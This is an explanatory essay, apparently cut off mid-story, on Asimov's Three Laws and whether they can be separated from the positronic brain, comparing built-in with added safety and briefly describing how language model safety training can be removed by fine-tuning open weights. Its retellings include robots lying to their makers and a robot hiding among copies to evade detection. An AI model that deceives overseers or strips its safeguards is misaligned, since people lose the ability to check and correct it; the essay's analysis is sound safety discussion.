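# The Three Laws as part of the positronic brain: Asimov's fictional model of built-in safety

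## The Three Laws, the positronic brain and two kinds of safety

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave the robots in his science fiction, starting in the early 1940s. His robots are machines with artificial minds, and a fictional company, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, makes most of them. They mine on Mercury, run power stations in space and look after children, and people are willing to buy them only because of the laws. The laws are part of the design of a robot's brain, which Asimov called positronic, rather than instructions that its owner reads out to it.

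Asimov, in *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection of his early robot stories, has a troubleshooter named Gregory Powell count the laws off on his gloved fingers. The scene comes from the story "Runaround", and the rules run as follows:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being". Nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It has to do what people tell it to do, unless an order would break the First Law.
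3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

The Three Laws are numbered in order of priority. A robot must refuse an order to hit someone, but it must obey an order to walk into danger, because obedience takes priority over its own survival. The First Law bans harming people, and its second half, the inaction clause, adds a duty to rescue them.

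Powell also explains what enforces the ranking. Each law sets up a "potential" in the brain, a push of a certain strength, and the strongest push decides what the robot does. His example is Speedy, a robot that his partner Michael Donovan has sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. Speedy is an expensive model, so the makers have strengthened its Third Law. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law potential is weak. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches, until at a certain distance the push away equals the push forward. Speedy circles the pool at that distance for hours, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. The two men try to drive it off with more of the gas. Speedy retreats but drifts back as the gas disperses, because they have only moved the point of balance. Powell then walks out into sunlight that would kill him within minutes, and Speedy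 comes to carry him to the shade.

So the Second Law's priority over the Third is a matter of degree, and the factory sets part of it. But the First Law always overrides the other two, at least in this story: "You could not beat Rule 1 potential."

### Where the laws came from

Asimov began writing robot stories before he had the Three Laws. His first, "Robbie", came out in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow", and he added the First Law to it only for the 1950 book. On 23 December 1940, aged twenty, he talked with John W. Campbell Jr., editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. According to Kirkus Reviews, Asimov was pitching a story about a telepathic robot, and the two then discussed the rules such a machine would have to follow.

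Asimov and Campbell each later credited the other with the laws. *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009), a blog post that draws on Asimov's autobiography, gives both versions. Asimov remembered Campbell making up the laws on the spot and counting them off on his fingers. Campbell said he had merely summarised the logic of the stories Asimov had already written. In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, the novelist Greg Bear has Campbell making the same point during the conversation itself. "Robbie", a story about a robot nursemaid that saves a small girl from a tractor, gives Campbell's account some support, since it was published three months before the two men talked. Asimov's friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the laws came out of a partnership, and Asimov happily adopted this explanation.

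The telepathic robot story became "Liar!", which Astounding Science-Fiction printed in its May 1941 issue. Its characters speak of one unnumbered "fundamental law". A mathematician recites it, saying that no human being may come to injury under any conditions, "even when such injury is directly ordered by another human". The law therefore already outranked obedience, but it still lacked a clause about harm through inaction. Asimov said he owed that clause to Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which mocks people who would never kill but see no need to go to much trouble to keep others alive. All three laws first appeared together in "Runaround", which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry dates to March 1942.

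Asimov wrote in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that he wanted robots with built-in safety because he was sick of the one robot plot in the magazines of his youth, in which a man builds a robot and the robot destroys him. His own robots would be industrial products that engineers had made safe. In a 1980 essay that Inside Science quotes, he said that he wrote about robots that were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

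### The positronic brain

Asimov describes the positronic brain as a "spongy globe" of platinum-iridium alloy, about the size of a human brain. In the stories, Lawrence Robertson, the founder of U.S. Robots, invented this brain, which replaced miles of relays and photocells.

In the stories, positronic brains are designed mathematically before they are built. Susan Calvin, the central figure of the early stories, learns as a graduate student to calculate the parameters that fix the brain's variables, and to construct brains "on paper" whose responses to a given stimulus she can accurately predict. In 2008, by the stories' calendar, she takes her doctorate and joins U.S. Robots as a "robopsychologist". Her job is to explain a robot's behaviour by reasoning from the laws and the robot's situation. In "Liar!" the company's director of research and its leading mathematician cannot see why a robot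 has been giving them false answers. Calvin works it out by asking what a robot that can read minds would count as injuring a human.

The company needs Susan Calvin largely because its predictions on paper are incomplete. In "Reason", Powell faces the first robot of a new type and reflects that "mathematical squiggles on paper" are not always much comfort. "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", from 1942, shows one limit of such predictions, which is that designers can calculate a robot's responses only to the stimuli they had in mind. When a robot built to work on the Moon gets loose in the American countryside, a company mathematician panics, because its brain is equipped only for lunar surroundings and nobody can tell how it will react to trees and running water.

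Beyond this, Asimov specified very little. The word "positronic" comes from the positron, the antimatter counterpart of the electron, which physicists had discovered in 1932. Positrons make a poor building material because, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Positronic Robots* entry points out, they react catastrophically with ordinary matter. Bear thinks that Asimov wanted a name for circuitry far ahead of anything that existed, and that this one sounded good. The stories contain no circuit diagrams or equations. Above all, Asimov never explains how a sentence containing the words "human being" and "harm" becomes a potential in a piece of metal.

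Asimov's stories can show what might follow if the laws were built into the brain, but they don't explain how to build them in. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for computer professionals, reads the stories as a thought experiment about a design, which seems right.

### Intrinsic safety and added safeguards

Clarke calls the laws "intrinsic to the machine's design" and concludes that the idea of breaking them should never occur to a robot. That conclusion depends on what "intrinsic" means, a question chemical engineers have thought about harder than most people.

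In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Trevor Kletz says that chemical works are usually made safe by finding the hazards and adding protective equipment to control them. Kletz, a safety specialist who had worked for the British company ICI, preferred to avoid the hazards. A plant can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or do without the dangerous step. He had summed this up in the title of a lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) dates to 1977. Three years earlier, a cloud of leaking vapour had exploded at a plant at Flixborough in England, where the process kept large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure.

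Kletz's clearest example is fire. A plant can install a water spray, but someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may stick. Fire insulation around the equipment doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and never put it back. The plant can instead use a material that does not burn.

The spray and the insulation are **added safeguards**, protections put onto a system that would also work without them. Their weakness is that the plant goes on making its product without the insulation, so nobody would notice from production that it was missing. The material that does not burn has **intrinsic safety**, which comes from what a thing is, so nobody can remove it while the thing still works. AIChE gives a much older example, a village on high ground that needs no dikes against the river.

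Sometimes the property that makes a substance useful also makes it safe. Waterworks can use sulphuric acid to adjust the acidity of drinking water, but a fault can add too much. Kletz recommends carbon dioxide instead, because any excess does not dissolve. But he warns that inherently safer designs do not guarantee complete safety. Ultraviolet lamps can replace flammable solvents in the curing of paints and glues, yet they are dangerous if someone points them the wrong way.

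One can tell the two kinds of safety apart by removing the protection and seeing whether the thing still works. In defence of his robots, Asimov lists the hilts of knives, the banisters of stairs, the insulation on electric wires and the safety valves of pressure cookers. These are rather poor examples of safety that can't be removed, since stairs, for instance, still work without a banister. He then predicts that in robots "built-in safeguards will be added", a phrase that combines both kinds of safety. His claim that no brain can be built without the laws is far stronger than anything one could say about a banister.

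"Runaround" also contains an added safeguard, alongside the built-in Laws. Powell and Donovan find older robots that will not walk without a human rider on their shoulders, a restriction Powell attributes to the makers' wish to reassure a nervous public. When Powell is dying in the sun, the robot he had been riding comes after him without a rider. It had always been able to walk alone, and the First Law overrode the restriction.

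Kletz's method makes plants safer by removing the hazard, whereas Asimov's robots remain physically dangerous. Robbie the nursemaid can bend a two-inch steel bar into a pretzel, and someone applying Kletz's method strictly would have built a weaker robot. If the robots are intrinsically safe, it is only because of how their brains work.

### How a language model is made

Researchers have also tested whether protections can be removed from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their experiments are hard to follow without knowing roughly how companies make these programs.

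A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model's behavior depends on its **weights**, which are learned numbers. A large model has many billions of weights, and the program combines them with the incoming text in a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers do not write the weights by hand, and they can learn almost nothing about what the model will do by looking at a single weight.

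The weights start out as random numbers, and **pretraining** is the first and longest stage of training them. The developers run the model over text from websites, books and computer code, typically trillions of tokens in total. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, many facts and a good deal of skill at reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. It also picks up whatever dangerous knowledge the text contains.

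At this point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developers train it on examples of good replies. They also grade replies the model writes and adjust its weights to make better replies more likely. Most of a model's safety training happens at this stage. For instance, the model learns to decline requests for help building a weapon. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, but it changes the same weights.

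**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters so that the model writes new ones in the house style. Much of post-training is fine-tuning by the model's maker, but anyone with the weights and suitable computers can do it, at a tiny fraction of what pretraining cost.

Who holds the weights therefore matters a great deal. Many companies keep them on their own machines and can filter both the text customers send and the text the model returns. Some also sell fine-tuning on their own terms. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download and therefore change. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples. The maker may still keep the training data secret. People who download such a model can run it without the company's filters. If the company later finds a fault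 in the weights, it can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

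## Asimov's claim that no brain can be built without the laws

Asimov's robots are intrinsically safe only if no positronic brain can work without the Three Laws, a claim this report calls **inseparability**. Three of his characters assert something like it: a father defending the family robot, the robopsychologist Susan Calvin, and a roboticist whom a detective consults about a murder. Their claims differ, and the roboticist, when pressed, describes the obstacle as time and money.

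### A father, a robopsychologist and a roboticist

In "Robbie", George Weston's wife wants the robot nursemaid out of the house. She says some little part will come loose and the robot will go berserk. Weston answers that a robot would be "completely inoperable" long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. He says it is mathematically impossible for the robot to harm a human being, but he shivers nervously as he dismisses the idea. Weston is a customer repeating what he learned when he bought the robot. He also mentions that a company engineer overhauls it twice a year.

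According to TV Tropes' *Robbie*, the 1940 magazine version lacked the First Law and only alludes to something in the robot's programming that makes it safe, and the manufacturer is the Finmark Robot Corporation rather than U.S. Robots. In that version, Weston argues that Robbie was built only to be a child's companion, so it cannot help being faithful and kind. The 1950 text keeps this argument and adds the one based on the First Law, which covers every robot the company makes, including those, such as mining robots, that the original argument would not make anyone trust.

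"Reason" (1941) came between the two versions, and in it a character says that the robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate". Asimov later called this line a hint of the Second Law, in an account that *Asimov's Robotics FAQ* reproduces. But a manufacturer's guarantee that its robots will be subordinate leaves open whether someone could build them differently.

Weston's 1950 claim is about which part of a robot fails first through wear or accident. Railway engineers design air brakes on a similar principle, so that a burst hose applies the brakes and stops the train. But a crew can shut off the brakes on one wagon and still run the train. A design that protects against accidents may not protect against people who deliberately bypass it, and Weston doesn't say what would happen if someone set out to change the First Law or designed a brain without it.

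In Asimov's "Evidence" (September 1946), the robotics expert Susan Calvin tells a politician that any positronic robot must conform to the laws, because "a positronic brain cannot be constructed without them". She doesn't explain why such a brain can't be built, and she allows no exceptions.

Even so, her claim that a brain cannot be built without the laws does not imply Weston's claim that it cannot run without them. Masons need a wooden frame to build a stone arch, but the finished arch stands after they remove the frame. Similarly, a brain might be impossible to build without the laws, yet able to run after losing them. The laws are fully inseparable from the brain only if both claims are true.

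Asimov (1953) returns to the question in *The Caves of Steel*, a murder mystery set several thousand years after people began building robots. Elijah Baley, a New York detective, suspects his partner, R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot that can pass for a man. He sends for Dr. Anthony Gerrigel, one of the most learned roboticists on Earth, who says that a robot could not possibly commit murder. Baley doubts this and asks why nobody can build a robot without the First Law. Gerrigel answers that building one would take a new basic theory and about fifty years.

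If Calvin is literally right, a brain without the laws could not be built in fifty years or any other length of time. Her claim and Gerrigel's can be reconciled if she meant that nobody could build one with the theory available in 2032, when "Evidence" takes place. That would be a natural way to talk to a politician. But on that reading, she agrees with Gerrigel that such a brain is possible.

Shmoop's *The Three Laws of Robotics*, a study guide, takes Calvin literally. It rightly says that the laws in the stories are a necessary part of building a brain, not software that a programmer could load or leave out, as many readers imagine. The guide then infers that leaving out the laws would produce a crazy robot or a pile of scrap, but Gerrigel expects his fifty years of work to end in robots similar to the modern models, which are neither. It also infers that nobody in Asimov's world can be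 truly intelligent without being truly good. This does not follow, because Calvin is talking only about positronic brains. Francis Quinn, the politician she is talking to, is clever and thoroughly unscrupulous.

### Gerrigel's argument

Gerrigel is the only one of the three who gives reasons. His argument runs:

1. A new type of brain, even one with only minor innovations, usually takes the entire research staff of a moderately sized factory up to a year to design.
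2. They can do it that fast only because a standard basic theory of the brain's circuits already exists, and they build on it.
3. The standard theory has the Three Laws among its assumptions.
4. Anyone who wants a brain that does not revolve around the laws must therefore work out a new basic theory first.
5. Developing that theory, and then getting from it to robots like the current ones, would take about fifty years.
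6. Nobody cares to do this.
7. So nobody builds robots without the First Law.

Daneel spells out the fourth step. Gerrigel, who has not yet noticed that Daneel is a robot, is delighted to have such an attentive listener.

He calls a brain without the laws "non-Asenion". The word looks like a joke by Asimov. According to Fancyclopedia 3's *Isaac Asimov*, when he was an unknown fan writing to science fiction magazines, they misspelled his name as "Isaac Asenion" in their letter columns.

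Baley accepts the first step. He once visited a robot factory and saw its library of films, each containing the mathematical analysis of a single type of brain. An average film took more than an hour to view, even though the symbols were highly condensed. No two brains came out alike, even when built to the same specification, which Baley understands to be a consequence of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Every film therefore needed appendices on the possible variations.

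The argument depends mostly on its third step. "Non-Asenion" also sounds like "non-Euclidean", and the comparison with geometry is useful. If a mathematician drops one of Euclid's postulates, every theorem that depends on it needs a new proof or has to be abandoned, but many others can survive. Euclid proved the first 28 propositions of his *Elements* without his parallel postulate, so they hold whether or not one accepts it. Gerrigel's estimate of fifty years implies that very little of robotics would survive without the laws, but Asimov never explains why.

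The third step does not show that a brain needs the laws either. The laws may be in the theory because the earliest designers put them there and everyone since has built on their work. Most of the world's railways keep their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart for much the same reason. Changing the gauge would be very expensive, but trains run well on other gauges.

### Curiosity and fear

Baley challenges the sixth step. He says people have been building robots for thousands of years, so surely somebody has had fifty years to spare. Gerrigel agrees, but says it is "not the sort of work that anyone would care to do". Baley doesn't believe him and replies that "human curiosity will undertake anything."

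Gerrigel's own figures support Baley. If the staff who can design a minor new model in a year spent fifty years on the new theory, the project would take about as much labour as fifty minor new models. An industry thousands of years old must have designed far more than fifty.

Gerrigel attributes this to the human race's "Frankenstein complex". He says the name comes from a medieval novel, which he has not read, about a robot that turned on its creator. People in Asimov's stories do fear robots. In "Robbie", the neighbours won't let their children near the Westons' house in the evenings, and New York bans robots from its streets between sunset and sunrise.

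Still, Baley's argument seems stronger. Geometry without Euclid's parallel postulate is again the natural comparison. For some two thousand years, most mathematicians assumed the postulate had to be true, and many tried to prove it from the others. In the early nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a geometry in which it fails, even though there was no practical demand for one.

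People might also have motives other than curiosity for building a robot without the laws. The Frankenstein complex, the fear that a robot will turn on its maker, deters only people who have it. A robot with the First Law would be useless as a soldier, so an army would have a reason to want one without it. A government that suspected its rivals of building such robots might start its own programme out of fear.

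Gerrigel becomes less certain when Baley asks about the Outer Worlds, the planets settled from Earth that make their own robots. He says he cannot speak from personal knowledge, but he is sure that if anyone there had designed a non-Asenion brain, or even worked out the mathematics, "we'd hear of it". A few minutes later he realises that Daneel, with whom he has been discussing robotics, is a robot from the Outer Worlds, and of a kind he has never seen. This makes it hard to put much trust in his belief that he would have heard of a secret theory.

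His conclusion also depends heavily on the world he lives in. If the standard theory of brains worked without the laws, or if a single company could develop a new theory in a year or two, robots without the laws would probably appear soon, and many of the stories would go differently. Language models already meet the first condition, since pretraining works whether or not anyone adds a rule against harming people.

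### Impossibility and expense

If a positronic brain without the Three Laws were impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, no one could build one, whatever their budget or motives. People could then be safe from such brains without knowing anything about why roboticists might want to build them.

The expense of developing a brain without the laws protects people only as long as nobody who can afford it wants to do it. That may be a long time if very few can afford it. Suppose each group that can afford it has a 1% chance of deciding to go ahead, independently of the others. With five such groups, the chance that none goes ahead is about 95%. With five hundred, it is less than 1%. A fall in the price can therefore remove the protection even if the Frankenstein complex is as strong as ever.

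Positronic brains might well shorten Gerrigel's fifty years, which are largely years of mathematical work. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, the world's economy depends on four giant positronic computers called the Machines. To design them, a team of mathematicians at the company spent several years calculating a brain that could itself do calculations of this kind. They used it to calculate a more complicated brain, used that one to calculate another, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. A brain with the First Law might refuse to help if it understood what the calculation was for, but then the laws themselves would be part of the reason that designing a brain without them takes so long.

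A new basic theory would also have to be developed only once. After that, on Gerrigel's own figures, each new type of lawless brain should take about a year, like any other. Another group could copy or steal the theory instead of developing its own. In Roger MacBride Allen's later novel *Caliban*, a robot without laws is possible because an inventor already has a new kind of brain.

The amount of work needed to build a brain without the laws does, however, protect well against accidents. Baley suggests that the Outer Worlds left the First Law out of Daneel by mistake. He argues that since nobody knows the theory of lawless brains, the designers "would not know what to avoid". Gerrigel says such a mistake is impossible, and on his own premises he is right. Designers who start from the standard theory include the laws even if they never think about them, and leaving the laws out would take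 fifty years of extra work.

Baley has chosen a difficult case, though, because Gerrigel has just agreed that a robot meant to pass for human needs a brain with properties as close as possible to those of a human brain, which has no First Law. To copy one closely, the designers may have had to depart from the standard theory, which would limit what Gerrigel can infer from how other robots are made.

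### One maker, leased robots and government inspectors

"Evidence" shows what else protects the public in Calvin's time. Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is about to run for mayor, and Quinn wants to stop him. Quinn's investigators have never seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, so Quinn concludes that he is a robot and takes the accusation to Alfred Lanning, the former research director of U.S. Robots.

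Quinn knows that U.S. Robots is the only manufacturer of positronic robots in the Solar System. It leases its robots and never sells them, so it still owns them and is responsible for everything they do. Strict rules limit the use of robots on inhabited worlds. Lanning adds that the company could not make a positronic brain in secret, because the government supervises brains too closely. When a robot wears out, the company reuses or destroys the brain.

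If nobody can build a brain without the laws, these arrangements are not needed to prevent one. They could instead serve to calm a frightened public or to make money, since leasing can be good business. IBM, for example, leased its tabulating machines in the 1940s. So the arrangements do not prove that anyone in the story doubts Calvin.

On Gerrigel's account, however, it matters a great deal that there is only one manufacturer and that it leases its robots. With one manufacturer, only one research staff has the experience to attempt a new theory, and government inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a project that lasted fifty years. Under a lease, the company still owns the brain, so the customer has no right to take it apart. In "Robbie", by contrast, Weston bought his robot outright for half a year's income, and after such a sale the company's main contact with the robot is an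 engineer's visit twice a year.

By the time of *The Caves of Steel*, the monopoly on making robots is gone. Gerrigel talks about factories in the plural, and the Outer Worlds build robots that Earth's experts have never seen. Only expense and fear now deter people from building a brain without the laws, whereas a monopoly and government inspectors once helped prevent it.

Those controls were never perfect. After the election, Calvin tells Byerley what she takes to be Quinn's full theory. In this theory, the real Stephen Byerley was a young lawyer with a talent for biophysics who lost his legs, face and voice in a car accident. He somehow obtained positronic brains, grew a human-looking body around one of them, trained it, and sent it into the world under his own name. Years later Calvin says she thinks the mayor was a robot, but nobody can prove it because he arranged to have his body atomised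 when he died.

If Calvin is right, a private citizen got around the monopoly, the leasing system and the inspectors. No disaster followed, and she thinks Byerley was a very good mayor. The injured man could grow skin and flesh, but nothing in the story suggests that he could design a brain. He had to use one made by U.S. Robots, and it came with the laws. The result would have been the same whether brains without the laws are impossible or merely far beyond one man's means, so the story does not settle which is true.

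### Testing for a robot, and testing for the laws

Quinn wants proof that Byerley is a robot, and Calvin offers him two methods. The physical method is to dissect or X-ray Byerley, but Byerley invokes his right to privacy and wears a shield that spoils the X-ray Quinn's agent secretly takes. Calvin has already given Byerley an apple, which he ate. She points out that this proves nothing, because anyone who could make so good an imitation would have made it able to eat.

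The other method is to watch how Byerley behaves. Every positronic robot obeys the Three Laws, so if he breaks one of them, he is not a robot. Keeping them would not prove that he is one, since people can keep them too. Calvin observes that the laws resemble the principles of many of the world's ethical systems. A good person protects others, defers to proper authority, and normally tries to stay alive. If Byerley does all this, he may be a robot or "may simply be a very good man".

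The half of the test that works depends entirely on the laws being inseparable from the brain. A voter might think Byerley equally likely to be a man or a robot. If no robot can hit a human being, then seeing him hit one reduces the chance that he is a robot to zero, whatever the voter believed beforehand.

Suppose instead that one humanlike robot in a thousand lacks the laws, and that such a robot would hit a heckler as readily as a man would. For a voter who began at even odds, the punch makes the odds that Byerley is a robot one to a thousand. For a voter who began at 99 to 1 in favour of a robot, they are about one to ten. If lawless brains are expensive but possible to build, a punch is good evidence that Byerley is human, but not proof.

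Byerley understands how much the public trusts the First Law. His men quietly spread the story that he has never hit a man and is unable to. While he is speaking to a hostile crowd, a heckler climbs up and dares him to throw a punch. Byerley knocks him down in front of a worldwide audience. Calvin tells a reporter, "He's human", and Byerley wins the election.

When Calvin next meets Byerley, she mentions the gap in the proof. A robot may strike another robot that looks human, and the injured man had been away in the country for three months before the election, long enough to build one. The trick works because the crowd believes that no robot brain can be built without the laws and takes the heckler for a man, so it doesn't require a brain that lacks them.

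Baley, by contrast, knows that Daneel is a robot and wants to know whether it has the First Law. If Calvin's claim is literally true, Daneel must have it. But Gerrigel has allowed that a robot without the law is conceivable, so he needs a test for the law itself.

Gerrigel carries out the test on the spot, in about fifteen minutes, with a stopwatch, a kind of triple slide rule and his *Handbook of Robotics*. He asks Daneel a riddle about the sex of a cousin and has the robot touch his fingertip. He explains that these tasks, which seem unrelated to harming people, work as a test because the First Law affects everything a robot does, so without it Daneel would react wrongly in two dozen obvious ways. He compares the test to a doctor tapping a patient's knee, and announces that Daneel has the First Law.

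Baley objects that nobody knows how a non-Asenion robot would behave. Someone who had never heard of Braille might conclude that a blind man could see because he knew what was in a book. Gerrigel replies that the blind man still could not read with his eyes, and that he has been testing the eyes, so to speak. But he cannot know that a robot without the First Law would fail his test. A doctor trusts the knee test because other doctors have tried it on patients with damaged nerves as well as healthy ones. Gerrigel admits that he has never had to use his test before, and as far as he knows, nobody has ever built a robot without the First Law.

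He adds that a robot cannot falsify its answers, because its brain is "completely analyzable" and roboticists know exactly how it must respond. But the mind-reading robot in "Liar!" gives false answers to the people who built it, and in "The Evitable Conflict" the company's director of research says that no human could check the Machines for errors.

Baley also cites the time he saw Daneel point a blaster at a crowd and show no ill effects afterwards. Gerrigel concedes that this is anomalous for a robot with the First Law. Baley has already taken the blaster from Daneel, who now asks him to open it. It has never held a charge and cannot fire. Daneel needed a blaster to pass as a detective, but carried a useless one to avoid hurting anybody by accident.

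## Brains altered at the factory: "Little Lost Robot" and "Robot Dreams"

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", published in March 1947 and set in 2029, U.S. Robots has secretly built twelve robots with only half of the First Law. One of them has gone missing, and Susan Calvin has to find it. Gerrigel, who lives thousands of years later in the same fictional history, knows of no robot ever built without the First Law.

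### What Hyper Base wanted

Hyper Base is a research station among the asteroids, where physicists are trying to build an engine for travel between the stars. The project received more than 80% of the previous year's public money for scientific research. The physicists sometimes have to step into a weak field of gamma rays, which is harmless to a person for half an hour but destroys positronic brains.

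Whenever a technician entered a field, the nearest robot ran in to pull him out. In a very weak field, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until the staff had cleared all the robots away. In a slightly stronger field, the robot's brain collapsed before it reached the man, and the base lost an expensive machine.

Major-general Kallner, who runs the project, tells Calvin that his staff explained to the robots that the man was safe for half an hour, but the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff also pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence on a remote chance, and gave them strict orders to keep out of the fields. Neither worked, because self-preservation is the Third Law and obedience is the Second, and both rank below the First. The robots were applying the laws correctly. The inaction clause sets no probability below which a robot may ignore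 a danger, so a very small risk to a human outweighed the near certainty of the robot's destruction.

Kallner therefore wanted brains without the clause on harm through inaction. In these brains the First Law reads "No robot may harm a human being". A robot with this law must not hurt anyone, but it has no duty to rescue anyone. (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that a faction of robots in Roger MacBride Allen's later sequels lacks the same clause.) The factory built the twelve brains without the clause rather than removing it from finished brains.

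The government offered U.S. Robots a fortune for the altered robots and threatened anti-robot laws if the company refused. It promised to take only twelve, use them only at Hyper Base, and destroy them once the engine worked. It insisted on secrecy because many people on Earth opposed robots, and the government's one answer to them had been that no robot could break the First Law. So the company left the serial numbers off every robot of this model, the NS-2 or "Nestor", and shipped the altered ones mixed in with normal ones. It also strictly instructed the altered robots never to reveal the change to unauthorised people. The company's mathematical director, Peter Bogert, knew about the order. Calvin, its chief psychologist, learns of it only after she arrives at the base, and says she would have resigned had she known.

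The government supervision that Lanning cites in "Evidence" does not stop robot brains from being altered at Hyper Base, because the government is the customer there. The alteration is kept secret only from people who might have objected.

Gerald Black, a young physicist who is behind with his work, loses his temper with the altered robot Nestor 10. In the middle of a string of obscenities, he tells it to "go lose yourself", and the robot obeys by hiding among 62 normal Nestors on a cargo ship that has stopped at the base. The staff now count 63 robots, all of which deny ever having worked there. None has a serial number, because of the secrecy. Calvin suggests destroying them all, but they cost $30,000 each, or nearly $1.9 million together, and Bogert wants to try something else first.

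### Bogert and Calvin on the altered brain

Bogert agrees with Calvin that removing the First Law entirely would be a disaster. He says it would cause complete instability, with "no nonimaginary solutions to the positronic Field Equations". This is the closest Asimov's early stories come to a mathematical reason why the Laws can't be separated from the brain. The equations presumably describe physical quantities in the brain, such as currents, which must be real numbers. If the only solutions involve the square root of a negative number, no such brain can exist in a steady working state.

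He also says that modifying the law lowers the brain's stability but keeps it "within the border of safety". Asimov prints no equations, but a toy example shows how this could be compatible with his view of removal. Take x² = s − 1, where s stands for how much of the First Law the brain contains. If s is 5, x can be 2. If s falls to 2, x can still be 1. If s is 0, x² has to be −1, which is impossible for a real number. A designer could weaken the law a good deal and still have a real solution, as long as s didn't fall below 1.

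Calvin accepts the mathematics but wants it translated into psychology. All normal life resents domination, she argues, and resents it more when the master is inferior. Robots are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer, and only the First Law makes them slavish. Without it, the first order anyone gave a robot would end in that person's death. She thinks the altered Nestors already feel some of this resentment, and that it will affect more of their behaviour than the missing clause governed. Similarly, a language model trained on one narrow fault sometimes develops others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

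Calvin's translation doesn't quite match what Bogert said. A brain whose equations have no usable solution should not work at all, but a robot that understands an order, resents it and kills the person who gave it has a working brain. If Bogert is right about removal, a robot with no First Law is no danger, because nobody could switch one on. Calvin's fear makes sense only if such a brain could run, at least for a while. So the two experts describe different outcomes of complete removal, though they seem to agree, and only Bogert's supports inseparability.

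Calvin's argument also gives the First Law a function that its wording does not. The Second Law makes robots obey, so by the wording of the rules, a robot that lost only the First Law should still carry out its first order. Calvin must think that the First Law also suppresses a resentment that no engineer intended. She supports this only by comparing robots with living things, and Bogert could dispute whether "all normal life" includes a machine that people designed.

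Bogert prefers to argue from the record. The first altered Nestors reached the base nine months earlier, and nothing had gone wrong until now. He interviews the others and finds them friendlier than normal, if anything, and proud of what they know. Black says they never refuse an order, but it maddens him that they tell people when they think they are wrong. Nestor 10 had received an order of the greatest possible urgency from the person most entitled to give it. Bogert thinks the robot was simply obeying when it hid among identical robots and lied about it, and he rather admires it for that.

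Calvin is alarmed that a robot has lied to her despite the strictest orders to tell the truth. She asks Bogert to calculate how likely an altered robot is to turn dangerous. He does the calculation but refuses to show it to her, saying only that there is a very small chance of breakdown in extreme and unlikely circumstances. She accuses him of protecting his chances of becoming permanent director. Whether or not that is fair, he is asking her to trust a safety margin she cannot check, and his employer would lose two million dollars if she were right about the danger.

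### How half a law permits a killing

Bogert challenges Calvin to name one way in which an altered robot could harm a human being, however offended it was. She imagines a robot holding a heavy weight above a man:

1. The robot lets go. It knows that it is strong and fast enough to catch the weight before it lands, so letting go does no harm, and the altered First Law permits it.
2. The weight is now falling because of gravity, and the robot is no longer doing anything to the man.
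3. The robot changes its mind about catching the weight. This is only inaction, which the altered law also permits, and the man dies.

Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", but the logic holds. Clarke concludes that cutting the inaction clause clearly undermined the rest of the First Law, and he takes the story as a warning that someone has to audit robots for compliance. The clause that Kallner regarded as a duty to rescue people also stops a robot from starting something harmless and then letting it become lethal. Without it, a robot could start filling a bath for an invalid, or set a vehicle rolling down a hill, and then let the person come to harm.

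In Calvin's example, the robot must change its mind after it lets go of the weight. A robot that dropped the weight already intending not to catch it would be harming the man by its own action, which even the altered law forbids. Removing the clause makes the murder possible but gives the robot no reason to change its mind, so Calvin's theory of resentment is needed to explain the motive.

### Looking for Nestor 10

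Calvin begins by interviewing all 63 robots, which takes five hours. Bogert lists the differences in their wording and graphs the timing of their replies, but finds nothing outside the normal range. They then turn to experiments.

In the first test, a man sits in a chair while a weight drops towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The robots watch from separate wooden cells, and photocells time how quickly each one runs forward. A normal robot has to run, because the inaction clause requires it to save the man. Bogert says this reaction is forced. Even after three or four drops, when the robots must know that the man is safe, they cannot stop themselves. An altered robot has no such duty. It can sit still without breaking its version of the First Law, because somebody else is dropping the weight.

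All 63 robots run forward, ten times out of ten. Bogert had hoped that the first drop would catch Nestor 10 off guard and make it start late, but robots make a free choice as quickly as a forced one. He says Nestor 10 simply chose to run. The Second Law explains this better, because Nestor 10 had orders to stay lost and obeyed them by doing whatever the others did. The experiment fails because nothing in Nestor 10's laws prevents it from copying a normal robot.

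Calvin then looks for a situation in which copying is impossible. She has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the chair, too many to jump over, and tells the robots that touching one means death, though a relay would in fact cut the current in time. A normal robot should run to save the man anyway, because the First Law outranks the Third. An altered robot has no duty to save him and, Calvin says, no orders on the matter, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat.

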